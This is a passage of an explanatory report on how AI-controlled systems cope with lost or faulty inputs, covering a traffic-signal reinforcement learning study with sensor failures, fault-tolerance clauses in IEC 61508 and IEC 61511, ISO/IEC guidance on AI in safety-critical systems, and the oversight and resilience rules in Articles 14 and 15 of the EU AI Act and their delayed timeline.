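In an early example, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) trained an agent to control the lights at a simulated four-way junction (*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*). Every ten seconds, the agent chose which group of lanes would get a green light, based on the queues that sensors reported. A failed sensor reported a queue of zero. At each step, a working sensor had a 1 percent chance of failing and a failed one had a 5 percent chance of recovering, so each sensor was out of action about a sixth of the time.

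An agent trained without these failures became unreliable and sometimes performed extremely badly. Agents trained with failures did much better, particularly with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one input. The table gives travel times in seconds for agents trained with failures. In the "long" failures, a sensor failed a tenth as often but stayed out ten times as long.

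| What failed | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for single lanes, short failures | 314.5 | 222.3 |
| Sensors for single lanes, long failures | 258.6 | 233.4 |
| All sensors for a group of lanes, short failures | 355.0 | 286.3 |
| All sensors for a group of lanes, long failures | 436.8 | 280.8 |

With every sensor working, the agent's travel time was 202.0 seconds, compared with 341.1 for lights on fixed timings and 300.4 for a conventional system that responds to traffic. Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that their agent still significantly outperforms both when its sensors fail. With dropout, that holds for single-lane failures. But when a whole group of lanes lost its sensors, the agent's lead over the conventional system was only 14 to 20 seconds, and results varied from run to run by about as much or more. Without dropout, the agent did worse than fixed timings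 in both single-lane and group failures.

These experiments removed inputs the agent used to make decisions but left its objective intact, so they don't show what a lost term would do to learning. Two of the design choices could still help. The agent received only the length of the longest queue in each group of lanes, so a false zero from one sensor had no effect if a neighbouring lane had a longer queue. A robot with two damage sensors could use the higher reading, although a sensor that failed at a high value would then stop it needlessly. The agent also received the time since each group's last green light, which didn't depend on the sensors and helped it avoid neglecting an undetected queue.

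A test of a lost side term should cover a missing value, a frozen value and a plausible but false one, because a check that catches the first may miss the others. It should include the worst moments, such as just before the robot chooses how to work. For each trial, the team can record the following:

- how long the system took to detect the loss
- how many updates it made in that time
- whether the fallback worked without the term
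- whether the engineers picked a clean checkpoint

A system trained with failures, as in the traffic experiments, can also become too used to them. If the robot learns to work well without its damage reading in an aisle of cardboard boxes, it may act the same way among glass jars. The team should keep some failures for testing only.

### What safety standards require

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown. Its general standard for electronic systems is IEC 61508. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes an early draft of the standard, in which one strategy is to tolerate faults by design. For example, diagnostic checks can detect some faults and let the system reach a safe state before anything dangerous happens.

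IEC 61511, the version of this standard for the process industries, is more specific about planning. It requires designers to specify in advance the actions that will achieve or maintain a safe state when the safety system has a fault, as Kenexis explains in a podcast on the standard. It also has a separate clause on the system's behaviour when it detects a fault (IEC, 2017).

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects it to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC (2026), the new edition clarifies how its scope relates to AI, but its AI requirements cover only the analysis of hazards and risks, with references to outside guidance. Its new requirements on diagnostic functions and on common-cause failures, such as one dirty lens that disables both a sensor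 and its fallback, may matter more for a lost term.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, offers guidance on AI in safety-critical systems. In one arrangement it covers, a safety function without AI protects equipment that an AI system controls. For the storeroom robot, this could be a simple circuit that cuts power to the arm when damage readings stop. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, would turn this kind of guidance into requirements. The specification's entry from DIN, the German standards body, is also titled *Artificial intelligence* and says that engineers should use the specification together with existing functional safety standards.

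### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has rules on safe stopping and backup plans, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to detect anomalies, override the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A button that froze the payment agent between a withdrawal and a deposit probably would not meet this requirement.

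Under Article 14, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This applies to the named person in the staged response, who may come to trust a green "tests passed" message.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and requires their providers to take technical and organisational measures to that end. One such measure is redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". These plans are optional, so a provider could try to show resilience by other means. For systems that keep learning in use, the article also requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen when a system learns from a survey that unhappy users have stopped answering.

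*What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, recommends a written fallback specification that states what the system does instead, who is notified, and how accurate the fallback should be. It adds that an untested fallback is only an assumption. This advice is sound, but it goes further than the wording of Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

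As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had by then amended it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay to the high-risk rules as the most consequential change. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

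- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards counts as complying with the matching requirements of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the others are still in development. Designers therefore have no harmonised standard for how quickly a high-risk system should respond to a fault.

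The storeroom robot may fall outside the Act's direct rules. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendments exempt products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation from the Act's direct application, although the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation. Article 14 also wouldn't require anyone to stop a training run that had lost its safety judge, because it concerns oversight while a system is in use.
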